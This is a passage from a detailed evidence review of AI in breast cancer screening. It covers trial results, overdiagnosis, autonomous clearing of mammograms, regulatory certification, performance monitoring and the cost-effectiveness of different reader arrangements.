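After this adjustment, AI-supported reading found 17.6% more cancer, with a confidence interval from 5.7% to 30.8%. Several other methods of adjustment gave similar results. A placebo analysis, in which there was no real effect to find, gave a difference of only 0.8%, but its confidence interval ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so it could have missed a fairly large bias. The study would understate the benefit of AI if radiologists also switched software after opening an image and seeing something worrying, because the tags would not capture this.

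The finding on recalls depends more on the adjustment. The AI group had 16% more recalls before adjustment, even though more of its examinations were tagged "normal", and slightly fewer after it. The most likely explanation is that pairs who recall many women also used the viewer more often. This is plausible, but a randomised trial would not need such a large correction.

The alerts give more direct evidence of how the AI helped. Radiologists saw 2,233 of them and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or fewer than two false recalls per cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the second reader might have flagged some anyway. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the rejected alerts.

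PRAIM provides less evidence about workload. Examinations tagged normal took 39 seconds to read on average, compared with 67 seconds for the others. Sossavi and colleagues cite this as a 43% fall in reading time, but that figure compares easy images with harder ones, all from the AI group. The researchers could not time readings in the ordinary software.

### ScreenTrustCAD: three readers for every image

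Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, used a paired design to avoid comparing unlike groups. At one Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and an AI system from Lunit each read every mammogram without seeing the others' results. If any of the three flagged an image, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. They could see the AI's score and the regions it had outlined.

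Because every flag led to a real decision, the researchers could count what each combination of readers would have found. Studies of old records can't do this, since if the AI flags an image that nobody acted on at the time, there may be no way to know whether further tests would have found cancer.

| First readers | Sent to consensus | Recalled | Recalled without cancer | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
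| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 1,379 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 1,295 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 615 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 1,447 | 269 |

Replacing one radiologist with AI would have found 11 more cancers and recalled 84 fewer healthy women, so choosing it doesn't require weighing missed cancers against false recalls. It would also have sent 21% more cases to consensus. For every 100,000 women, that means 1,562 more discussions and 100,000 fewer readings. Even if each discussion took two radiologists as long as five readings each, the extra discussions would use only about 16% of the reading time saved.

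This result depended on the consensus step. The AI flagged mammograms from 1,898 women whom both radiologists had cleared. The consensus radiologists recalled 87 of these women (4.6%), 19 of whom had cancer. By comparison, they recalled 40% of the women whom at least one radiologist had flagged. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that knowing two colleagues had seen nothing made the consensus radiologists more likely to dismiss the AI's flags. If so, the trial underestimates how much cancer the AI can find.

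AI alone found four fewer cancers than two radiologists and recalled 764 fewer healthy women, or 191 for each additional cancer missed. If a miss is as bad as 14 to 33 false alarms, as Dutch practice implies, AI alone would be the better choice. If a miss is as bad as 1,250 false alarms, as the London professionals judged, AI alone would be worse, ignoring the cost of reading. But two people still decided on every recall, and they knew what the original radiologists had thought. A clinic without the first two readers would lose that information, so its consensus decisions might be less accurate.

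The paired design has another drawback. All three readers read every woman's mammogram, so the researchers can't later compare interval cancers between combinations of readers, as MASAI could between its groups. They also can't calculate absolute sensitivity until follow-up reveals the cancers that all three readers missed or the consensus radiologists dismissed.

### GEMINI: what ran live and what was simulated

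GEMINI took place in Aberdeen between February and October 2023. Only one of its 17 arrangements affected women's care, and in that one the AI added to the readers' work. After ordinary double reading, the AI flagged 1,345 examinations of women the readers had decided not to recall. Two or three senior readers reviewed each one and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra 11 increased detection by 10.4%.

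Each additional cancer therefore took about 122 further reviews and four false alarms, which is worthwhile at almost any of the cost ratios discussed earlier. Most reviews took less than 30 seconds, often because an earlier mammogram showed the same harmless feature. Four of the 11 cancers had already been to arbitration, so at least one reader had probably been suspicious before the case was dismissed.

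The reported saving in work comes from a simulation by de Vries and colleagues, in which the AI replaced the second reader whenever it and the first reader agreed not to recall. Combined with the live check, this would have reduced human readings by 31%, with almost no change in recalls. The saving is 31% if one person reviews each additional flag, 25% if two do, and 19% if three do. The simulation also assumes that first readers would behave the same way if they knew the AI might be their only backup.

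The percentages apply only to images that the AI could read. It rejected about one in ten because they fell outside its intended use, and a software fault kept nearly 5,000 other examinations from reaching it. The fault probably had little effect on the comparison, since cancer and recall rates were almost the same with and without the fault. The rejected images matter more, because a programme would still need two people to read them.

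### Second reader, triage or assistance?

Sossavi and colleagues' meta-analysis pooled 13 studies with about 1.03 million examinations and grouped them by what the AI did. A ratio of 1 means the result was the same as reading without AI.

| Design | Cancers found (95% confidence interval) | Recalls (95% confidence interval) | Initial human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as second reader | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) | Usually halved |
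| AI triage | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) | Mostly 44–70% fewer |
| AI marks as assistance | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) | No change |

The evidence that triage works best is weaker than it appears. Of the five triage studies, only MASAI kept a person on every image. In the others, the software cleared some women by itself, which removed any false alarms that a radiologist would have raised on their images. MASAI's recall rate rose by about 5% at the interim analysis, so the 11% reduction in recalls is mainly evidence about leaving images unread by a radiologist. The close agreement on cancer detection arose because most of the researchers had chosen thresholds to preserve detection.

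The results for AI as a second reader vary with the rule for settling disagreements. In a German study that recalled a woman if either reader flagged her, recalls rose by 90%. Where a person settled disagreements, the number of cases needing arbitration sometimes roughly quadrupled. In ScreenTrustCAD it rose by 21%, which was much more manageable, although the meta-analysis wrongly lists this as a 21% decrease.

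Nearly all the second-reader studies simulated the AI's use on old records, which probably makes AI look worse. When the AI flagged a cancer that the original readers had missed, the simulation usually had to rely on the readers' decision, so the AI's detection often didn't count. That may be why the pooled studies found slightly less cancer with AI as a second reader, while ScreenTrustCAD, where clinicians followed up on the AI's flags, found slightly more.

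Which radiologist the AI replaces can matter too. RSNA's *Easing Workload Pressures While Maintaining Cancer Detection Accuracy* describes a Danish simulation with more than 249,000 mammograms. Replacing either the first or second reader with AI roughly halved the number of readings. Cancer detection was maintained when AI replaced the first reader, but sensitivity fell by 1.5% when it replaced the second.

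The evidence on assistance is the thinnest, coming from one Spanish and one American study. Each compared women screened before the software was introduced with different women screened afterward. The American study found 43 cancers among 5,883 women with AI and 41 among 7,002 women without it. The meta-analysis searched for studies up to January 2024, so it leaves out PRAIM, now by far the largest study of AI assistance.

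### Would the additional cancers have caused harm?

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have harmed the woman in her lifetime. She may have surgery and radiotherapy that she doesn't need, and neither she nor her doctor can tell. Overdiagnosis also happens without AI, but a system that finds more cancer could make it more common.

In MASAI's final figures, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published percentages imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76. Yet the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The groups should have started with about the same amount of cancer, so most of the extra cancers found, perhaps 65, probably would not have caused symptoms within two years.

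Some of these cancers would have appeared later, and finding them early may have helped, but others might never have appeared. Both kinds raise sensitivity as the trial measured it, so the increase from 73.8% to 80.5% does not by itself prove that women benefited. AI added hardly any false alarms in MASAI, so its value to women depends largely on how many of these cancers were dangerous.

Many of the additional cancers were carcinoma in situ, which is confined to the place where it began, usually a milk duct, and in some cases never spreads. At MASAI's interim analysis, 22 of the 41 additional cancers were in situ. In PRAIM, AI-supported reading found 1.4 in situ cancers per 1,000 women compared with 0.8, and 5.2 invasive cancers compared with 4.8, though the invasive difference could be chance. It also found fewer of the fastest-growing invasive tumours, 0.6 per 1,000 compared with 0.8.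 That lower rate may reflect chance, leftover bias or the larger share of tumours with no recorded grade in the AI group. It is not a benefit, since reading an image differently can't prevent a tumour that is already there.

Other findings are more reassuring. Lund University describes the additional cancers in MASAI as mostly small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and three of the four in situ cancers in GEMINI were high-grade, the kind most likely to become invasive. But a small invasive cancer can be harmless, especially in an older woman, so we can't tell from the type of tumour whether the additional cancers would have caused harm.

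Longer follow-up could show whether AI only finds cancers earlier or also finds harmless ones that would otherwise have gone undetected, which is overdiagnosis. If AI only finds cancers earlier, women in the AI group should have fewer cancers at later screens, and the totals in the two groups should converge. A lasting excess in the AI group would point to overdiagnosis. This comparison works only if the other group continues to be screened without AI. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce AI-supported screening. If women in the comparison group are now screened with AI too, it may also find harmless cancers in them, and the totals could converge even if overdiagnosis is common.

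### Other software and countries with one reader

Each of the four studies tested one company's product. MASAI used Transpara, PRAIM used Vara's system, ScreenTrustCAD used Lunit's, and GEMINI used Mia, from Kheiron. Good results from these four are encouraging, but they don't show that another product would do as well. The companies were also involved in the studies to varying degrees. Vara employees co-wrote the PRAIM paper and Kheiron employees co-wrote the GEMINI paper, though the Aberdeen team did its analysis in a secure workspace that Kheiron could not access. Lunit reimbursed the Stockholm hospital's costs.

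Even the same product may perform differently after it is moved or upgraded. In Aberdeen, Mia flagged 14.6% of examinations, up from 13.0% in an earlier study there. Kheiron had recommended recalibrating it, but the clinic had no time to do it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a similar problem with Google's system, whose threshold needed recalibrating when British screening services ran it on new patients.

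The results are harder still to apply in countries such as the United States, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to save. Under MASAI's rule, an American clinic would do about 10% more readings, because the tenth of examinations with the highest AI risk scores would gain a second reader. Cancer detection might improve more than in Sweden, since the existing standard is a single reader, but none of the four studies made that comparison.

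False alarms are a particular concern. In ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists dismissed 95% of the flags that only the AI had raised after discussing them together. An American radiologist working alone would have to dismiss such flags without consulting colleagues. In the American study in the meta-analysis, the recall rate stayed near 12% after the software was introduced, which suggests that radiologists can do so. However, that rate was already several times as high as in the Swedish trials.

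### What EDITH can settle

In November 2026, England's health service began inviting women to EDITH, a trial that will include nearly 700,000 women at 30 British sites over three years. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, it will test whether most images need only one specialist when AI assists. A specialist will still see every image, and staff will make all the clinical decisions. The researchers have tested four AI systems for accuracy and plan to use them in the trial. The UK National Screening Committee did not recommend AI for breast screening when the GEMINI results came out, according to Rigley's *AI spots breast cancer too small for doctors to see*.

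EDITH may be large enough to show whether AI reduces interval cancers, which MASAI left open. If AI reduces them by 12%, the confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 0.78 to 0.99, just enough to rule out no effect. This assumes that half the women have AI-supported reading and that interval cancers are as common as in MASAI. British women wait three years between screens, compared with two or less in Sweden, so there should be more interval cancers and a somewhat clearer answer. The longer wait will also delay the answer, because the last women will not reach their next screen until about 2032 if recruitment takes the planned three years.

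Because EDITH uses several AI systems at 30 sites, it should also show whether the benefits depend on one product or one hospital with enthusiastic staff. Comparisons between individual systems will be less precise, because each will read only some of the images. Overdiagnosis will take longer to measure than interval cancers, because researchers must follow women through later screening rounds. A specialist will look at every scan, so EDITH cannot show whether leaving some scans to the software alone would be safe.

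## Can some images safely go unread by any person?

AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, comes closest to testing this. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* summarises the results, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. The trial included 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 attending routine screening. Just over half had ordinary digital mammography, and the rest had tomosynthesis, a 3D form.

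Transpara scored every examination from 1 to 10. Under the AI strategy, a score of 1 to 7 counted as normal without any human reading, and two radiologists read the other examinations with the software's help. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination without AI. The investigators applied both strategies to every woman, so radiologists read even the mammograms that the AI strategy cleared. This paired design shows which cancers radiologists found in those mammograms.

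| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Human readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Examinations cleared without a reader | 0 | 19,917 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The AI strategy cut readings by 63.6%. The investigators had set a non-inferiority margin of 5%, relative to standard reading, for both detection and recall. This allowed detection to fall to about 6.0 per 1,000, but it rose by 15.2%. Recall could rise to about 5.0%, but it rose by 14.8% to 5.5%, so it failed the test. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) and *Breast Imaging in Focus* (Bahl, 2026) both incorrectly report that recall met the standard.

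The AI strategy's failure on recall is not a strong reason to reject it. The percentages imply about 222 more recalls, of which 30 led to a cancer diagnosis, or between six and seven false alarms for each additional cancer. Even Dutch practice implies that missing a cancer is worse than that many false alarms. The additional recalls do reduce the work saved, however. At the Norwegian average of 41 seconds per reading, the 39,834 readings saved would have taken about 450 hours, and assessing 222 more women at an hour each would use up about half of that.

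The type of cancer is a greater concern, because nearly half of the additional cases were carcinomas in situ, which might never have spread. The AI strategy found 10.1% more invasive cancers (about 16 cases) and 35% more carcinomas in situ (about 14 cases).

### How many cancers did clearing lose?

AITIC took radiologists off the low-scoring images and, at the same time, gave them AI help with the others. The published counts make it possible to separate the effects of these two changes.

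The two strategies together found 252 cancers. Both found 174, only the AI strategy found 54, and only standard reading found 24. The software had cleared 11 of those 24, so no radiologist read them in the AI strategy. The other 13 had scores of 8 or more, but the radiologists working with AI did not pick them up. All 54 cancers that only the AI strategy found were in images that radiologists read. Compared with standard reading, clearing therefore missed 11 cancers, while AI support found 54 more and missed 13.

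ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) compares 11 cancers missed with the company's software to 54 missed without it. This comparison leaves out the other 13. The article also weighs the benefit of AI support against the harm of letting AI clear images that no person reads, although a programme can use AI support without letting it clear images.

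If two radiologists had also read the low-scoring images, the programme would have found 239 cancers instead of 228, or one more cancer for about 3,600 additional readings. Having one radiologist read them, much as in MASAI, would take half as many readings. According to ScreenPoint Medical, 91% of the additional cancers, which would be ten of the 11, had been noticed by only one of the two standard readers. A single reader would then have found about six, or one for every 3,300 readings.

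Those six cancers justify 19,917 readings only if the readings cause few enough false alarms. If one missed cancer is as bad as 60 false alarms, and one reading is as bad as 0.01 false alarms, the reader is worth having only if fewer than about 0.8% of the cleared women would be recalled needlessly. With these weights, the decision is close. A programme that gave misses more weight, as most patients in the surveys did, would keep the reader.

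The count of 11 is probably too low. Radiologists read the high-scoring images both with and without AI but the low-scoring ones only without it, so they had fewer chances to find cancers in the low-scoring images. Cancers that both strategies missed will appear later as interval cancers. Because the design is paired, as in ScreenTrustCAD, the investigators cannot compare interval cancers between the two strategies, but they can count how many occur in women whose images the software would have cleared.

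*Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reviewed 46 interval cancers, and its counts suggest that 19 had scores of 1 to 7 at the earlier screen. Clearing these women's images without a person reading them would not have made things worse for them, because their screening had already ended in a normal result. The harm from clearing comes only from the cancers that readers would have found, which are fewer than the cancers present.

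### How AITIC compares with other evidence

Several studies of old records have measured the share of cancers found by radiologists that software would have cleared. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, an early test, used 2,652 examinations, about a quarter of them with cancer. More recent work used real screening populations in Norway. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* covers ordinary mammograms, and Yao and Chae (2026) describe a study of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*. PRAIM also provides an estimate, because radiologists in the ordinary-reading group read images that Vara's software had tagged normal.

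| Images | Share cleared | Radiologists' cancers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Early test | 47% | 7% |
| AITIC | 64% | 5.6% |
| PRAIM, ordinary-reading group | 53% | 2.0% |
| Norway, ordinary mammograms | 70% | 1.8% |
| Norway, tomosynthesis | About 70% | 2.7% |

AITIC's loss is two to three times as high as in the more recent studies, although 11 cancers are too few for a precise comparison. Nine of the 11 were in tomosynthesis examinations, a rate of about 1.0 per 1,000 cleared examinations, compared with 0.2 per 1,000 cleared ordinary mammograms. A split this uneven would occur by chance only about one time in 30. Radiologists may find more faint cancers with tomosynthesis, which would leave more for the software to miss. Whatever the reason, a programme that uses both methods should check whether a score of 7 means the same thing on each.

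AITIC's results also come from one hospital district and one make of machine. The trial excluded women with breast implants or symptoms, according to its registration (Maimónides Biomedical Research Institute of Córdoba, *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*). The registered hypothesis includes the cut-off of 7, which suggests that the investigators did not choose it to suit the results.

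### Why a negative predictive value of 99.9% proves little

Companies and researchers often defend letting AI clear images by quoting the negative predictive value, which is the share of cleared people who are healthy. This figure is high when disease is rare, even if the AI misses many cases. If 80 of 10,000 women have cancer and a programme clears 6,000 of the 10,000, the negative predictive value is about 98.7% even if all 80 women with cancer are among those cleared.

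| How the programme chooses the 6,000 | Cancers cleared | Share of all cancers | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 48 | 60% | 99.2% |
| With poor software | 24 | 30% | 99.6% |
| With better software | 12 | 15% | 99.8% |
| With good software | 6 | 7.5% | 99.9% |

If women were cleared at random, 99.2% of those cleared would not have cancer. Random clearing would also have scored 99.2% on the real data that *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* used to compare clearing thresholds, which included 864 women with cancer among 114,229 mammograms. A drop from 99.9% to 99.8% doubles the number of women with cancer who get a normal result.

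In *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening*, Hall (2025) reports on a Californian study whose researchers argued that radiologists can probably trust low-risk results because the negative predictive value was high. The software rated 58% of ordinary mammograms and 68% of tomosynthesis examinations as low risk, with negative predictive values of 99.9% and 99.8%. Sensitivity at that threshold was 94% and 89.2%, so the low-risk groups contained about 6% and 11% of the cancers. Those percentages are much more useful than the predictive values to a programme deciding whether to leave the images unread.

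AITIC's cleared images had a negative predictive value of 99.94%, counting only the known cancers. Comparing the software with chance is more informative. It missed 11 of the 252 cancers, whereas clearing the same number of images at random would have missed about 160. The software clearly sorts images well, but a screening programme still has to decide whether missing 11 cancers is acceptable.

### How many cleared images are enough?

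A small study can easily find no cancers among the images that software clears, even if the software is unsafe. If each cleared image has a probability r of showing a cancer, the chance of finding none in n images is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is about 5% when n × r = 3. So a programme that checks n cleared images and finds no cancer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

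| To show that the rate is below | Cleared images needed, with no cancers |
|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.5 per 1,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.1 per 1,000 | 30,000 |

If a test finds no cancers in 500 cleared images, it can only rule out cancer rates above 6 per 1,000, which is close to the rate in women whose images have not been sorted.

The rule applies only when the count is zero. AITIC's 11 cancers in 19,917 cleared images give a rate of 0.55 per 1,000, and the corresponding upper limit is about 0.9. With no cancers, the limit would have been 0.15. The calculation also assumes that the programme knows who has cancer. If two radiologists read 6,000 cleared images and find no cancer, they have shown that clearing would miss few of the cancers they can find. Only follow-up can show how many cancers the images contain.

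### What Vara's certificate permits

In September 2026, Vara announced that its software had received CE certification for what it calls autonomous triage. A CE mark allows a company to sell a device in the European Union. The software is in Class IIb, which MedTech Dive describes as medium to high risk. In June, Vara (2026) had said that its software was permitted to read alongside a radiologist and to act as an independent reader.

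According to Vara, the software may now report examinations as normal without a radiologist reading them if it classifies them as clearly normal. At least one radiologist must read all other examinations. The permission covers organised screening only, and national guidelines still determine whether a programme can use it. Vara does not expect programmes to adopt it immediately. The company says this is the first such certification for breast imaging anywhere.

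The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that Vara has not named the body that assessed the software, and that PRAIM, the study Vara cites, tested AI-supported double reading. The 2% figure for PRAIM's "normal" tags is some evidence about clearing mammograms by AI alone, but it may be too low, because radiologists could see the tags and may have rushed through those images. The certified product may also use a different threshold.

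By contrast, a prospective trial has tested Transpara for clearing images without a human reader, but its maker, ScreenPoint Medical, states that the product's certificate does not cover that use.

### Would monitoring catch a failure in time?

Vara attributes the certification largely to a monitoring system called ATMON. The company says ATMON sets each site's threshold and tracks changes in mammography machines, the software's condition and daily performance, along with cancer detection and recall rates. If any of these moves outside fixed limits, radiologists at that site go back to reading every image.

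Google's system and Mia both shifted in British services, which is independent evidence that programmes need this kind of monitoring. A change in how many images the software flags shows up quickly. PRAIM's 12 sites each screened an average of about 1,900 women a month. If the software normally cleared 60% of them and a new machine raised this to 65%, the change would be visible within a week or two.

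Missed cancers are much harder to notice, because no one reads the images that contain them. A site of that size finds about 13 cancers a month, and chance alone often moves the count up or down by three or four. If the software began clearing half of all cancers, the fall in detection would be fairly clear after about two months. If it began clearing an additional 5%, the site would need about 15 years of data to see the fall reliably from its detection rate alone. Pooling data from many sites would shorten this, but only if the same fault affected all of them.

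In its descriptions of ATMON, Vara does not specify how far detection would have to fall before images went back to radiologists. A programme could also look for missed cancers in the random sample of cleared images it needs for updating its rule, but the sample would have to be large, because at AITIC's rate two readers would find about one cancer in every 1,800 images. Interval cancers are the most direct measure, but an average PRAIM site that cleared 60% of its images would need about five months to clear 6,000, then two years to find out how many of those women had developed cancer. By then it would have cleared nearly 28,000 more.

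Radiologists also notice images that are blurred or leave out part of the breast. Software can't find a tumour that lies outside the image, so a low score can be correct for what the image shows without ruling out cancer in the rest of the breast. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* quotes the AITIC investigators, who recommend automated image-quality checks and continuous surveillance of the AI before a programme leaves images unread.

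### Eye screening: unreadable images and missed appointments

Autonomous reading began in eye screening. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which The Next Web describes as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. It detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Staff in a primary care clinic take the photographs, and no clinician interprets them.

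The task has some advantages over mammography. The software looks for one disease, and that disease is much more common in people with diabetes than breast cancer is in women who attend screening, which makes accuracy easier to measure. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points takes about 140 cases of the disease. A study would need more than 17,000 people to find that many at a prevalence of 8 per 1,000, but only 1,400 if one person in ten has the disease.

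The comparison with existing care may also differ. If a primary care clinic has no one who can interpret retinal photographs, the alternative to the software is a visit to an eye specialist, which many patients might never make. In a national programme with trained graders, the software would replace readings that people already do, much as in breast screening. Such a programme can send difficult images to its graders, whereas a clinic without graders has to refer the patient.

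Some photographs are too dark or blurred for anyone to judge, often because of a cataract or a small pupil. Advanced retinopathy can also cause bleeding that blocks the view, so people with unreadable images may be more likely to need treatment. In a hypothetical group of 100 people with retinopathy that needs a specialist, ten have unreadable images and the software flags 81 of the other 90. A study that leaves out the unreadable images would report a sensitivity of 90%. The sensitivity for all 100 people is 81% if the clinic counts those ten as clear, and 91% if it refers them all.

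Referral helps only people who attend their appointments. If two thirds of the 91 people do, about 61 see a specialist. Raising the software's sensitivity from 90% to 95% would add three, while raising attendance to 80% would add 12. A programme could therefore gain more from booking appointments and following up with people who miss them than from buying better software.

Breast screening also has images that can't be left to the software, such as the mammograms it rejected in Aberdeen and those of women with implants, whom AITIC excluded. A programme that planned its staffing on AITIC's 63.6% saving would have to add back the readings for all these women.

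### Chest X-rays: a high average from very different studies

Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of software that separates normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. Pooled sensitivity was 97.8% (confidence interval 94.8% to 99.1%). Pooled specificity was 94.8%, but its confidence interval of 53.0% to 99.7% is too wide to be of much use in planning. The reviewers report that software handled an average of 42.3% of images without a person and conclude that such systems are ready for clinical practice.

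The reviewers call that average weighted, but it equals the simple mean of the 12 datasets they list, so a set of 810 images counts as much as one of 1.3 million. Weighting by the number of images would give about 77%. The percentages also don't all measure the same thing. The 28% listed for a Danish hospital study is the share of normal images that the software cleared. The software cleared only 8.5% of all images, according to the reviewers' counts.

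Four of the datasets show how much the setting matters. The last column gives the negative predictive value in another form, so 1 per 1,000 means 99.9%.

| Setting | Abnormal images | Images cleared | Sensitivity | Abnormal images per 1,000 cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General population, India | 0.3% | 99.8% | 66.7% | 1.0 |
| Visa centres, United Arab Emirates | 1.5% | 71.5% | 96.2% | 0.8 |
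| Health screening, South Korea | 11.0% | 42.9% | 97.2% | 7.1 |
| Hospitals, Netherlands | 13.5% | 53.0% | 92.0% | 20.3 |

The software in the Indian study missed a third of the abnormal images and still had a negative predictive value of 99.9%. The software in the Korean study missed fewer than 3%, but its negative predictive value was lower, at 99.3%. A programme that chose between them by negative predictive value would pick the software that missed a much larger share of abnormal images.

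Only two of the 11 studies were prospective, and only one of those was a large study in real-world conditions. That study, led by the review's first author, Vasilev, covered 575,549 X-rays in Russia. Its sensitivity of 99.9% and specificity of 100% are hard to accept. They would mean that 45% of people in the general population had an abnormal X-ray, although the review gives the usual range as 1% to 20%, and that the software never flagged a normal image in more than half a million X-rays. One possible explanation is that every image the software passed to a radiologist was counted as abnormal, whatever the radiologist found.

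The number of misses doesn't depend on that assumption. The software cleared 315,491 images, of which 290 (0.9 per 1,000) were abnormal. Its sensitivity would be 99.7% if 20% of all the people had an abnormality, but 95.0% if only 1% did. The software could therefore be excellent or only as good as several others in the review.

### Why clearing is easier for some tasks than others

Chest X-rays are harder to clear than retinal photographs because "normal" means ruling out many different abnormalities. The studies that listed their abnormalities used between 9 and 75 categories. A missed old scar, which may do no harm, lowers sensitivity as much as a missed early lung cancer, which may be fatal. A sensitivity of 97.8% is therefore a poor guide to harm unless researchers also report which abnormalities the software cleared. Misses are easier to compare in mammography and diabetic eye screening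 because each concentrates on one main disease, although some breast cancers are far more dangerous than others.

Researchers can also establish more easily who had breast cancer, because a biopsy can confirm a cancer and follow-up can reveal one that everyone missed. Many chest abnormalities never lead to a definitive test, so researchers may have to rely on radiologists' opinions. Vasilev and colleagues identify differences in these reference standards as one source of the disagreement between studies.

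The case for leaving images unread also depends on who is being tested. In a hospital, many patients have an X-ray because they are already ill, so there are fewer normal images to clear and a missed finding may need treatment that day. People in a screening programme have no symptoms, and most will have another test later, which gives a second chance to find what was missed. That chance is more valuable if the next test comes soon. The Californian researchers who thought radiologists could trust low-risk mammograms were writing specifically about annual screening. In Córdoba, a woman whose cancer the software cleared would wait up to two years for another mammogram, and in England she would wait three. The same software and threshold could do more harm in England, because a missed cancer would have an additional year to grow.

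## Which arrangement gives the most health for the money?

The harm from a missed cancer depends on when the next test comes, how old the woman is and how well treatment can still work. Health economists try to account for these factors by simulating women's lives from their first screening invitation until death and adding up their health and costs. They measure health in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), where a year in perfect health counts as 1 and a year in poorer health as less.

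### From accuracy to years of life

Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, simulated women whom England's health service (the NHS) invites for breast screening every three years from the age of 50. The model gives each woman an age at which she would die of something other than breast cancer. About 9% develop breast cancer between 50 and 74, and for each of them the model also sets the age at which a mammogram could first show the cancer and the later age at which symptoms would reveal it. If she attends screening between those two ages, the sensitivity of the reading arrangement determines her chance of having the cancer found. A missed cancer may be found at the next screen or through symptoms.

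The model then randomly assigns the cancer a stage, which tends to be earlier for cancers found at screening than for those found through symptoms. Survival depends on the woman's age, the stage and how the cancer was found, and the cancer may recur for up to 25 years. Each stage has a treatment cost and a loss of quality of life. False alarms also add costs and reduce quality of life.

In the model, one person plus AI finds 219 more cancers at screening per 100,000 women invited than two people do, with 23 fewer cancers at stages III and IV and 39 fewer deaths. Deaths can fall by more than advanced cancers because some cancers move from stage II to stage I, and because the model uses better survival rates for screen-detected cancers than for others at the same stage. Those better survival rates are doubtful for cancers that only the AI finds. Screening tends to pick up slow-growing tumours,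 which have better survival anyway, and finding a fast-growing tumour at screening doesn't make it grow more slowly.

### The NHS result

To compare arrangements, Hill and Roadevin used net monetary benefit, which is the number of QALYs multiplied by the price the payer accepts for one QALY, minus costs. They took a price of £20,000 from 2025 guidance by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on value for money. They also discounted future costs and QALYs by 3.5% a year, so a benefit 20 years away counts for about half. These are the results per woman invited, compared with two people and no AI:

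| Arrangement | QALYs gained | Value of the QALYs | Money saved | Net monetary benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.00009 | £1.80 | £159.55 | £161 |
| One person plus AI | 0.00019 | £3.80 | £31.07 | £35 |
| Two people plus AI | 0.00023 | £4.60 | −£72.79 | −£68 |

AI alone adds an average of about 47 minutes of healthy life per woman, and two people plus AI add about two hours. These averages are very small because most women never develop breast cancer and the large gains go to only a few.

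Cost savings make up 99% of the net benefit of AI alone. The 95% interval for its health effect runs from a loss of 0.00077 QALYs to a gain of 0.00094, so AI alone could either improve health or harm it. Even the largest loss in that interval is worth only £15 per woman at £20,000 per QALY, which is why AI alone was the most cost-effective arrangement in every simulation.

### Are the savings worth the additional deaths?

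AI alone saves £128 more per woman than one person plus AI, but 1,535 of every 100,000 women invited would die of breast cancer, compared with 1,506. For every 100,000 women invited, the health service would save about £12.8 million more and 29 more women would die, which is about £443,000 saved per additional death.

The economic case for accepting this is that the money could save lives elsewhere. At £20,000 per QALY, £443,000 buys 22 QALYs. An average woman in the model has 14.6 discounted QALYs left at age 50, so AI alone would still rank first even if each additional death lost that many.

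The QALY figures are harder to accept. AI alone produces about ten fewer QALYs per 100,000 women than one person plus AI, which is only a third of a QALY, or four months of healthy life, for each of the 29 deaths. A woman who would have died at 70 but lives to 85 in ordinary health gains about 12 QALYs, or just under five after discounting back to age 50. Earlier diagnosis offsets some of this gain, since a woman who learns of her cancer sooner also starts treatment and worry sooner, and some of the deaths may come late in life. But the paper's main text doesn't reconcile the QALYs with the deaths, and it gives the deaths without confidence intervals.

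The decision whether to keep the human reader depends heavily on which figure is used. With the model's QALYs, the reader costs about £1.3 million per QALY gained, which no health service would pay. If each death means a loss of five QALYs, the cost falls to about £89,000 per QALY, which is still far above £20,000 but low enough that people could reasonably argue about it.

### Does "AI alone" include people?

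The accuracy figures come from ScreenTrustCAD, the Stockholm trial. In the arrangement Dembrower and colleagues called single reading by AI, two radiologists still discussed every examination the software flagged, and they recalled only about a quarter of those women. Hill and Roadevin describe the same arrangement as full replacement of both human readers, and they don't mention a consensus step for it in their main account of staffing costs.

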